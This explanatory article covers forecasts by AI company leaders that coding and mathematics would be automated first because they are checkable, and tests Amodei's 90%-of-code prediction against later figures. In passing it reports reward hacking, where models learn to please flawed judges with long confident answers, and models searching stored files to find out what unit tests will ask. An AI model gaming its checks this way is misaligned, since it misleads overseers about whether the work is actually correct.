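# AI company leaders' predictions that coding and mathematics would be automated first because they can be checked

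## What does it mean for work to be checkable, and why would AI learn it first?

Between 2024 and 2026, the heads and researchers of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would take over software and mathematics before other skilled work. These companies build large language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code and mathematical arguments. Several of the forecasters reasoned that a computer can run a program to see whether it works and check a proof step by step, while nobody has a comparably quick way to tell whether a novel is good.

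Work is checkable, or "verifiable" as people in the field more often say, when a person or a machine can judge quickly, reliably and with little effort whether the result is right. A task can be hard to do and still easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and hardly any to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, by contrast, means more or less redoing the addition. Some work is harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when an answer key makes a contest problem in mathematics trivial to check.

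Wei generalizes from such cases to what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. He considers a task more checkable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Nobody has measured whether the relationship is proportional, so this is more a rule of thumb than a law. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers have proposed. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample is biased toward his conclusion.

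### Unit tests and proof assistants

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and reports whether it gave the expected result. The documentation for *unittest*, a tool for writing such tests in the programming language Python, includes one for a function that turns text into capitals. The test gives the function the word "foo" and passes if the function returns "FOO". A computer can run this test in a fraction of a second and repeat it as often as anyone likes.

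An incorrect function can also pass the test, for example by returning "FOO" whatever anyone typed. Programmers therefore write many tests, but *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that these still cover only a fraction of the possible inputs. A program can pass them all and be wrong on the rest. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats this as an asymmetry, in which a failure is evidence of an error but a pass means only that the program avoided the errors somebody thought to look for.

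A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, a notation exact enough for a machine to read. AI companies mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean accepts the statement 1 + 1 = 2 and rejects 1 ≠ 1 by calculation, but for most theorems the author has to supply the steps. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, includes a short proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The proof splits the assumption into its two halves and puts them back together in the other order. A proof assistant requires this level of detail for every inference, down to the basic axioms. This is a stricter standard than unit testing, because a theorem that passes holds for every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many, while a unit test checks only the cases someone wrote.

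Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author meant, a distinction that The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* draws. If someone wants a theorem about all even numbers but mistakenly writes one about multiples of four, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run their own tests before trusting Lean code written by an AI.

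The checker can have bugs as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a cut-down example. So even for proofs, checking is very reliable but not perfect.

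### Learning from the check

Language models first learn by imitating text that people have written, which requires someone to demonstrate what to do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, describes an alternative, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, for tasks where the right method is hard to demonstrate but the right answer is easy to recognise. The model finds its own method and is graded only on its final answer.

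A contest problem might have the answer 70, which the trainers have on file. The model attempts the problem many times. It picks each piece of text partly at random, so one attempt might set up an equation, another might try small cases, and another might make an arithmetic slip. A short program compares each final answer with 70 and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. For code, unit tests take the place of the answer key. As the model improves, the trainers need harder problems, because it learns nothing more from problems it always solves.

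Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), compares this to practice. A model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and receive a reward for the good ones.

A simple example shows why the quality of the check matters. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A perfect check identifies any successes, and the model can learn from them.

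If the check is replaced with a judge, some wrong answers will be accepted. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, and 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct. The judge accepts 40 of the 50 correct answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the 230 accepted answers are correct. Wrong answers are so much more common that the 20% accepted by mistake outnumber the correct ones. Even with a judge that was right 95% of the time, only half of the accepted answers would be correct. For 95% of them to be correct, the judge would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

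Training can still work when the judge makes some mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the judge still approves correct attempts four times as often as wrong ones, and over enough attempts the model should improve, only more slowly. Mistakes with a pattern do more harm. If the judge tends to favor long, confident answers, the model will learn to write them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* gives it as the main objection to using a second AI model as the judge.

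Even a perfect check is of little use in training when the model almost never succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 20 attempts will contain a success only about 2% of the time, so the check rarely finds a correct answer to reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with checkable rewards. The older method in its title, in which people compare answers and the model learns from their preferences, provides plenty of signal, but much of it is noisy. The paper treats the two methods as complementary, since a pass or a fail usually captures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

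### The R1 paper and what followed

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the method. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a general language model using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to copy. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer. In programming contests, the code had to pass hidden tests.

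The algorithm scored each attempt by subtracting its group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 is right, it scores about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group.

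R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the consensus answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Training improved an ability the model already had to some degree. DeepSeek notes that the original model had already learned a good deal of mathematics and code, enough to produce plausible attempts for the check to select from.

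DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the experiment because it had no good way to determine whether they were correct. The mathematics problems therefore had short final answers, and a lucky guess or a faulty argument earned full marks if it reached the right number. (In the multiple-choice science questions, which had four to eight options each, a blind guess would succeed between 12.5% and 25% of the time.) DeepSeek also made little use of the method on real software projects, because running their tests took too long, and reported no huge improvement there. Those projects had tests, but the work could not be checked quickly, as the definition of checkable requires. For writing and similar work, the company found no dependable check. It used learned judges sparingly because it had seen that models exploit them as training goes on.

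In September 2025 *Nature* published the work as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues. Gibney reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that other researchers were by then trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar expansion to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said training had begun with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and was spreading to many other tasks.

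One way to extend this approach is to make the check stricter. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* proposes replacing unit tests with formal proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must guarantee. This removes the problem of untested inputs, but somebody has to write the specification, and a proof usually needs more than the program and specification alone. Another way is to loosen the check so that it covers more kinds of work. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) breaks a request into a checklist, has a language model judge each item, and rewards the fraction that the answer satisfies. Partial credit can reward unfinished work, and the judgments are noisy. The 17% in the worked example illustrates the kind of problem that noise can cause, though a judge assessing one narrow item may do better than 80%.

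### Five things that "falls first" can mean

A forecast that coding or mathematics will "fall first" to AI, or that AI will automate it first, may mean any of five things, and people who disagree about whether it came true often have different meanings in mind.

| Sense | What someone would count |
|---|---|
| Test scores | How well models do on fixed sets of problems, compared with people or with the models' results in other fields |
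| Lines written | The share of some body of code that AI produced; the figure depends on which code one counts |
| Whole tasks | Work that AI carries from the request to a finished result without human help; in software, this is end-to-end software work |
| People employed | How many people employers still pay to do the work |
| Open problems | Questions that nobody had answered until an AI did |

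The gaps between these can be very wide. When Patel asked by what measure software engineering was nearly automated, Amodei described a spectrum. It starts with AI writing 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next, AI does 90% of whole tasks, including setting up machines, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. A 90% fall in demand for engineers is further along. Amodei complained that people had mistaken his forecast about lines for one about jobs. He said engineers could move up to managing the work even if AI did all their present tasks. Patel objected that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, already write all the lines in one sense, and that a count of lines is a poor guide to how much more anyone gets done.

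The argument from checkability supports some of the five senses of "automated" better than others. It is strongest for test scores, because a test with an answer key is the kind of check that training needs. It is nearly as strong for lines of code where good unit tests exist. It is weaker for whole tasks, because an engineer also decides what to build and whether a design will still make sense in two years, which unit tests cannot settle. Employment depends on prices, demand and employers' choices, so even if a model passed every check, that would not determine how many engineers lost their jobs.

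Open problems have no answer key, so a model's answers cannot be checked by matching them against known ones, as DeepSeek did. A model may also succeed so rarely that thousands of attempts produce nothing to reinforce. But if an attempt succeeds and comes with a proof in Lean, a computer can confirm it without knowing the answer beforehand.

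## Who said coding and mathematics would go first, and what reason did they give?

In July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek published R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng described mathematics and code as "closed, verifiable systems". That verifiability made R1's training possible. Over the next two years, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers at several companies made related statements, though they meant different things and gave different reasons. The table lists the main statements by date. Several mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever a human mind can.

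| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Claim | Reason given | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, head of DeepSeek | Press interview | Mathematics and code are natural testing grounds for AGI | They are closed and checkable, somewhat like Go | Two, five or ten years for AGI; none for mathematics or code |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Podcast | Programming will be among the areas that change fastest | A model can run its code and see the result; programming is close to the people building AI | At least 90% on typical programming tasks in ten months |
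| March 2025 | Amodei | Public talk | AI will write 90% of code, then essentially all of it | None given with the forecast | Three to six months, then twelve |
| May 2025 | Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | Podcast | Software agents will do close to a day of a junior engineer's work | Software is very checkable; it is also valuable | By May 2026 |
| July 2025 | Jason Wei, AI researcher | Essay | AI will solve every solvable problem that is easy to check | Checkability | "The next few years" |
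| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Panel at Davos | It is easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics than natural science | Partly that the output is checkable | None for coding; even odds of AGI by the end of the decade |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Same panel | Models may do most or all of a software engineer's work | None given with the forecast | Six to twelve months |
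| February 2026 | Amodei | Podcast | AI will do end-to-end software work | He is very confident about tasks that can be checked | One or two years |
| February 2026 | Hassabis | Summit in Delhi | Models win olympiad gold yet slip on elementary mathematics | None; he was complaining of inconsistency | None |
| April 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | Podcast | Mathematics and physics tests can stand in for general intelligence | Their use as a yardstick | September 2026 for an AI "research intern", March 2028 for a fully automated researcher |

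Few of these people explicitly said that coding and mathematics would be automated first. Amodei's forecasts are about code and include little about mathematics. Liang was talking about where to do research. Hassabis came closest to making this claim, but he hedged it with "partly".

### Checkability as the reason

In an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, a Chinese news outlet asked Liang how long AGI would take and how DeepSeek planned to reach it. He said two, five or ten years, and admitted that even people inside the company disagreed on a roadmap. DeepSeek had bet on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and on language itself. Liang compared mathematics and code to the board game Go and said that AI could reach a high level of intelligence in such systems by teaching itself.

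Go has fixed rules, everything a player needs is on the board, and a count at the end shows who won. A program can play itself as often as the computers allow and learn from the results without human supervision. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly in this way. Hassabis said at Stanford in June 2026 that DeepMind chose games because they are self-contained, let a system practise repeatedly in safety, and have clear objective functions, meaning a score that measures how well the system is doing (transcribed in McDowell, 2026). DeepMind was therefore choosing its problems for something very like checkability from its founding in 2010.

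When a program plays Go against itself, one side always wins, so every game produces a signal. But a model can fail a mathematics problem on every attempt, as Douglas pointed out to Patel in May 2025. Hassabis described a similar problem with DeepMind's first project, a system that played the 1970s video game Pong. For what felt to him like six months, and may have been two, the system lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent while the company's money ran out. Then it won a point, and before long it was winning matches. The score had been just as easy to check when the system was losing every point. Douglas said language models mostly avoid this early period of constant failure because of what they already know from ordinary text.

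Liang said where he expected progress toward AGI, not that programmers or mathematicians would lose their work before anyone else. He allowed that AGI might also require engagement with the real human world. His remark comes first here because he gave the reason early, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

Amodei made a fuller argument in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, asked him how programming would change. One of his two reasons was that a model can write code, run it, see the result and interpret it, which he called closing the loop. The other was that programming is what the people who build AI do all day. He did not use the word "verifiable" in that answer, but the first reason is the same idea, and it applies when people use the finished model as well as in training, as it later did for R1. A model that is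 fixing a customer's program can run it, read the error message and try again before the customer sees anything. Amodei said that hardware and biology do not allow this. Earlier in the conversation he had said that the biggest problem in biology is that researchers cannot see what is going on.

He said models had gone from 3% in January 2024 to 50% in October on what he described as typical real-world programming tasks, and he guessed they would reach at least 90% in ten more months, or about September 2025. He thought AI could probably do the kind of task most programmers do by 2026 or 2027, if that task is defined narrowly as writing code. He expected programming to survive as a job for at least the next two to four years, with people moving to design as AI took over writing the code. He also complained in advance that people on Twitter would quote the dates without the caveats.

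Douglas, who worked on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, gave the most direct answer. When Patel asked him why models had become so much better at software engineering than at everything else, he replied, "In part, because software engineering is very verifiable." He said that code either compiles or doesn't, while there is no such test for a great essay. He granted that unit tests are imperfect, since models sometimes look through stored files to find out what a test will ask for.

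His rule of thumb was that a model does well at a task if somebody can give it a good feedback loop, and struggles otherwise. In May 2025, models still struggled with work that was loosely defined, touched many files or needed a lot of exploration. But he predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would be able to do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work.

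Douglas also thought AI would probably do Nobel Prize work, or at least strongly assist with it, before it wrote a novel that won a Pulitzer Prize, because science has more layers of checking built into it. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei was doubtful about both kinds of work, listing a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and a novel as hard to verify.

The two colleagues disagree because they don't separate the different things that make work checkable. An experiment can settle whether a gene-editing method works, and scientists will mostly accept the result, but it may take months and cost a great deal. No experiment can settle whether a novel is great. If speed and cost matter most for training, a scientific discovery and a novel are both far from code, as Amodei says. If agreement on what counts as success matters more, Douglas is right to put the discovery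 closer.

Hassabis is closer to Amodei on this. At Davos on 20 January 2026, he said it was a little easier to see how AI would automate engineering work, coding and mathematics, "partly because they're verifiable what the output is". He added that in some natural sciences you will not necessarily know whether a compound you have built or a prediction about physics is correct, and testing it by experiment takes longer. The World Economic Forum used speech recognition to make its transcript and warns that it may contain errors, but Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) has the same wording in its own transcript.

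Hassabis's "partly" allowed for another obstacle. He thought current systems lacked the ability to come up with the question or hypothesis, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity. That limit applies within mathematics too, where thinking of a conjecture worth proving is a separate job from proving an existing one. So even his version of the prediction does not cover everything a mathematician does.

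He again pointed to checkability when the moderator asked whether AI could improve itself without people in the loop. For coding and mathematics, he could "definitely see that working". He was unsure about messy domains where answers are hard to verify quickly, and he thought robots and other hardware could slow the process. He also saw a remaining theoretical question about how much of natural science can be solved with engineering and mathematics alone.

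Hassabis's best-known success, AlphaFold, is hard to place in a simple ranking of fields. The system, for which he shared a Nobel Prize, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which is natural science. He told the Stanford audience that the problem had a clear objective, since a folding protein minimises its free energy, and that biologists had spent some 50 years determining the structures of about 150,000 proteins by experiment. DeepMind could train on those structures and check its predictions against them, and it then predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Biologists had already done the slow, expensive checking, so this fits the checkability argument well. But it means that checkability favours particular problems rather than whole fields, and some of those problems are in biology.

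In his July 2025 essay, Wei predicts that any solvable problem with his five properties will be solved "in the next few years", whatever its field. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by a refined kind of guess-and-check. The method doesn't have to learn anything useful for other problems, because somebody wants the answer to this one.

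This forecast is hard to disprove, because "a few years" is vague and, if a checkable problem stays open, someone can always say it was not solvable. The essay is more useful as a warning against treating all code as checkable. Wei thinks anyone can tell whether a site like Instagram is working, although it takes engineers years to build, but that checking some data-processing programs takes as long as writing them. Even Instagram is harder to check than he suggests, since an ordinary visitor can see that the pictures load but can't tell whether the passwords are safe.

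Amodei returned to this reason in February 2026, when he told Patel he was 90% confident of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The other half was the possibility that AI masters checkable tasks but falls short on the others. He was very confident about tasks that can be verified, and he expected AI to do end-to-end coding within one or two years and saw no way it would take ten. He was less certain about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel, but was still "almost certain" there was a reliable path to those.

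By these figures, checkability makes only a small difference, about five percentage points over ten years. The difference in timing is also small. When Patel asked about video editing, a job that depends on months of learning one client's taste, Amodei's hunch was one to three years, compared with one or two for coding. He predicted that coding would go first, but not that editors and novelists would be safe for a decade.

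### Forecasts without that reason

The forecast that newspapers repeated most came in March 2025. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He was answering a question about jobs and used programming to show how people keep the parts of a job that AI does badly. He said programming was one area where AI was making the most progress, but he did not say why.

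A few minutes before the forecast, he had explained why nobody can guarantee how an AI model will behave, and had contrasted models with code, "where you can do formal verification". He did not connect this point to the forecast. The public argument that followed was not about checking either. Fortune (2025) reported that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said the share would be more like 20–30%, because for every simple case where automated programming makes sense there is a complicated one where it does not.

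At Davos ten months later, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end to end. As evidence, he cited engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model wrote. He was interested in code mainly because models that are good at coding and AI research would help build the next models, which would then arrive faster. Hassabis gave the checkability argument on the same stage, a minute or two after Amodei's prediction.

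He called this a loop as well, but it differs from the one he described to Fridman in 2024 to explain why programming would move quickly, in which a model runs its program and reads the output. In the 2026 loop, AI helps to make better AI, which was his reason for expecting everything else to move quickly once programming had. This second loop gives a company a motive to work on code first, whether or not code is easy to check.

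OpenAI's dated targets concern research more than programming. In an interview on 9 April 2026, Pachocki confirmed a target of September 2026 for a system at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher, according to a summary by Chiang. By the time of the interview, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was doing most of the actual coding inside the company. These targets are goals for OpenAI's own work, so they don't depend on a theory about which profession will be automated first.

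Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code and leads work on it, went further. Platformer reported in 2026 that he believes the end of software engineering as people know it is already under way. Two earlier guests in the same series disagreed with the general idea: Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour would be hard to automate, and James Manyika of Google said that technology had become better at automating tasks but not jobs. Both were talking about white-collar work broadly, so their views conflict with Cherny's if he means employment, but they don't conflict with a forecast about lines of code.

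At the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis called current systems "jagged intelligences". They can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if a question is put in a certain way (quoted in Asianet Newsable, 2026). This is a problem for the view that checkability settles which work is automated first, because elementary mathematics is very easy to check. Checks allow a model to learn from its successes, but evidently do not ensure that it can do every easy task in the same field. Hassabis was making a point about consistency, which he considers necessary for AGI, and did not rank professions.

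### Other reasons

In 2024, Amodei also argued that the farther a skill is from the people building AI, the longer AI will take to disrupt it. He was sure that AI would change agriculture, but agriculture is very far from the work of an AI company's staff, while programming is their main job.

Douglas, speaking as an insider, said that researchers love working on the standards of intelligence they themselves respect, and "this is why math and competitive programming fell first". Researchers admire a model that beats them at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but care little if it beats them at building a spreadsheet. On this account, AI companies worked on mathematics because they employed mathematicians and competitive programmers.

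He also gave a commercial reason. He said coding was "immensely valuable" and somewhat more tractable than getting a model to operate ordinary software by mouse and keyboard, so a company short of people would assign the next person to coding. He thought operating software was slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop but not fundamentally different, and he expected it to be solved with enough effort.

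To test that belief, Patel asked whether an AI would be able to do his taxes on its own by May 2026. Douglas did not think it could do them with a high degree of trust. He repeatedly said that it depended on someone at one of the companies caring about it, and guessed that one person working for a month would be enough for the simpler parts, such as clicking through the tax software and searching email for receipts. Much of tax work is checkable, since the arithmetic is right or wrong and the rules are written down. If Douglas was right that attention was what was missing, then checkability makes it possible to train an AI on a task, but something else determines whether anyone does. He did not measure how much each factor contributed, and because he was choosing what to work on, he could describe those choices better than what would have happened without them.

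Patel offered Amodei his own explanation in February 2026. He thought coding had progressed quickly because a program's source code is a written record of nearly everything a newcomer to the project needs to know, which few other jobs have. A model can read the code in one go, while a human colleague takes six months to learn it. Amodei accepted this description but was more optimistic, suggesting that a model may not need to learn on the job if it can read everything relevant. Neither of them said what this would mean for work in which most of the knowledge is in people's heads. Patel had earlier said he still hired people for tasks that take in text and produce text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, because he could not coach a model over time as he would an employee.

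OpenAI's research leaders have valued mathematics as a measure of progress. According to the account in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), the April 2026 interview treats mathematics and physics problems as proxies for general intelligence. Seven months earlier, in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Pachocki and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described their larger goal of building an automated researcher that produces new, economically valuable ideas. That aim gives OpenAI a reason to care about hard mathematics even if no customer asks for a proof.

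OpenAI's work on mathematics also casts doubt on the assumption that the subject is easy to check. Contestants at the olympiad write out full proofs, and a grader has to read them. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the company's three-person olympiad team concluded from its result that reinforcement learning and longer computation can tackle "hard-to-verify tasks". The team had preferred general techniques to tools made for mathematics. Liang and Hassabis used mathematics as an example of work whose results can be checked, while OpenAI's team presented its success as evidence of progress on work that is hard to check. They can all be right, because a numerical answer with a key, a proof in Lean and a proof in English prose take very different amounts of effort to check. AI's success at mathematics therefore does not by itself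 support the argument from checkability.

Checking can also help after training, while a model is working on a question. Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, told Sequoia Capital that longer thinking helps with a problem like a sudoku, where the solver can recognise the right answer, but does not help someone trying to name the capital of Bhutan. His account predicts which questions benefit from longer thinking, but it is of little use for predicting which jobs AI will change.

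### Dates, reasons and hindsight

The speakers divide roughly into those who named a date and those who gave checkability as the reason. Amodei set a deadline for his 90% forecast, the best known of these predictions, and gave six to twelve months at Davos, but he mentioned checking neither time. Liang and Hassabis gave the reason but put a date only on AGI. Wei also gave the reason, and his "few years" is hardly a date.

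Three statements give both the reason and a date, and all three come from Anthropic. Amodei gave the reason with a ten-month guess in November 2024, Douglas did the same for software agents in May 2025, and Amodei did it again for end-to-end coding in February 2026. Half of the six statements that rest on checkability therefore include a date that can be compared with events. Amodei's March 2025 forecast also looks less like a bare assertion given what he had told Fridman four months earlier, since he had no need to repeat that reason in an answer about employment. The November guess and the March forecast both point to about September 2025, although the first concerns the share of test tasks that a model solves and the second the share of code that it writes.

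Speakers who gave a date showed that they were willing to be wrong. It is unclear whether checkability helped anyone foresee the order, because most speakers brought it up after the progress had begun. When Amodei told Fridman that programming would change fast, models had already improved from 3% to 50% on the programming tasks he cited. Patel asked Douglas why models had become better at software, and Hassabis began his remark at Davos by mentioning remarkable progress. These were good explanations of progress that people could already see. Liang spoke earlier than the others, but DeepSeek had already built models for mathematics and code, so he was partly defending his company's choice.

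In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei what had changed most since they last talked three years earlier. Amodei said the technology as a whole had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but added, "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." Computers could run a program and report the result just as well in 2023, so by his own account, the ability to check code might not have been enough for him to predict where progress would come.

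## Did AI come to write most code by the dates given?

Amodei's forecast of March 2025 is the easiest of these predictions to test, because it has both a percentage and a date. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" "in three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". That second prediction fell due in March 2026, but the word "may" makes it hard to say what would have proved it wrong.

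He did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast as something "we are finding", so he could have been describing Anthropic, but an audience at a foreign-policy institute had good reason to think he meant software in general. He also did not say what counts as code. An engineer may write a short script, run it once and delete it, and also change a program that millions of people use. A company that counts both will report a different share of AI-written code from one that counts only the program change.

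Amodei was clearer that his forecast covered only who writes the code. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, decide its overall design and judge whether that design was secure.

### Amodei's later accounts

In September 2025, as the forecast period was ending, Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He complained, as he would again in February 2026, that people had mistaken the forecast for one about jobs, but a share of 70% would still have fallen short of what he forecast. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, collected this and his other remarks in an October 2025 post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and guessed that he had only a vague sense of the true share.

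A month later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant that the model wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* didn't mention teams, and the article changed "many" to "most".

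By February 2026 he was claiming less. He told Patel that his forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. That is much easier to satisfy than the original forecast, which was about "the code" without that limit. He also called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" for the automation of engineering. He remembered making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven.

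### The share at Anthropic

Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code at Anthropic in October 2025, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into the shared program it maintains and ships. The estimate excluded one-off scripts and the programs that models write during their own training. Redwood thought AI's share of all useful code, including scripts run only once, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but warned that this is hard to measure. Its evidence was public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so the 50% is an informed guess. One employee had told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood concluded was false.

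In January 2026, people at Anthropic were still giving different numbers for how much of its code AI wrote. Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he had not edited any code by hand for more than two months and had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging) the day before. He said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson said 70% to 90% for Anthropic as a whole and about 90% for Claude Code's own code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

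In June 2026, Anthropic published a figure with a stated method. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. A footnote explains that Anthropic's leaders were also counting scripts and experimental code when they said 90% or more. It adds that the 80% may be too low because the system that traces lines to Claude misses some of them, and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

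These corrections could close the gap. Suppose the system traces 81 of every 100 merged lines to Claude. If automatic generators produced ten of the other 19 and those are excluded, Claude wrote 81 of 90 lines, or 90%. If the system instead missed nine lines that Claude wrote, the share is also 90%. Anthropic gave no breakdown, so the merged share may or may not have reached 90% by May. Redwood had guessed that the forecast would take nine to fifteen months to come true at Anthropic, which put it between December 2025 and June 2026. May 2026 was the fourteenth month, so that guess was about right or slightly optimistic.

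AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote just over 80% of that, the lines not traced to Claude still come to almost 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Some of those lines are automatic or wrongly attributed, and some engineers say they no longer write code at all, so people at Anthropic probably do type much less than they did. But the two published figures alone are also consistent with engineers writing as much as ever and Claude adding several times more. Redwood similarly argued that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises AI's share much faster than it raises useful output.

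### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, as McKenna (2024) reported. The share was 50% in autumn 2025, and on 22 April 2026 Pichai put it at 75%, all of it subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's share was therefore about half when Amodei's window closed and still below 90% seven months later.

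The AI-generated share of Google's new code took about a year to rise from 25% to 50% and about half a year to rise from 50% to 75%. The 75% figure also covers a different way of working. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai said engineers used to prompt an AI to complete a piece of work and now supervise teams of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by themselves. Meta was aiming for a similar share by mid-2026.

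Microsoft's share was much lower when Amodei spoke. Its head, Satya Nadella, said in spring 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the company's code. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) set this beside Benioff's claim that AI did up to half of the work at Salesforce in functions such as engineering and customer support, but that figure covers work in general and can't be compared with a share of code. Even shares of code are hard to compare, because a company that counts every suggestion an engineer accepts while typing would report a higher share than one that counts only whole changes by an agent.

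The only evidence from OpenAI is individual accounts and a vague total. A researcher who posts as "roon" said in January 2026 that he no longer wrote any code himself. The claim that Codex was writing "most" code by April could mean 55% or 95%.

### Software in general

In autumn 2025 The Information, a technology news site, took the forecast to be about all software and asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into actual use. This is weak evidence because it rests on a chatbot's reading of industry surveys. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a startup called Julius AI, told the site he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which is the code for the part of a website or app that users see.

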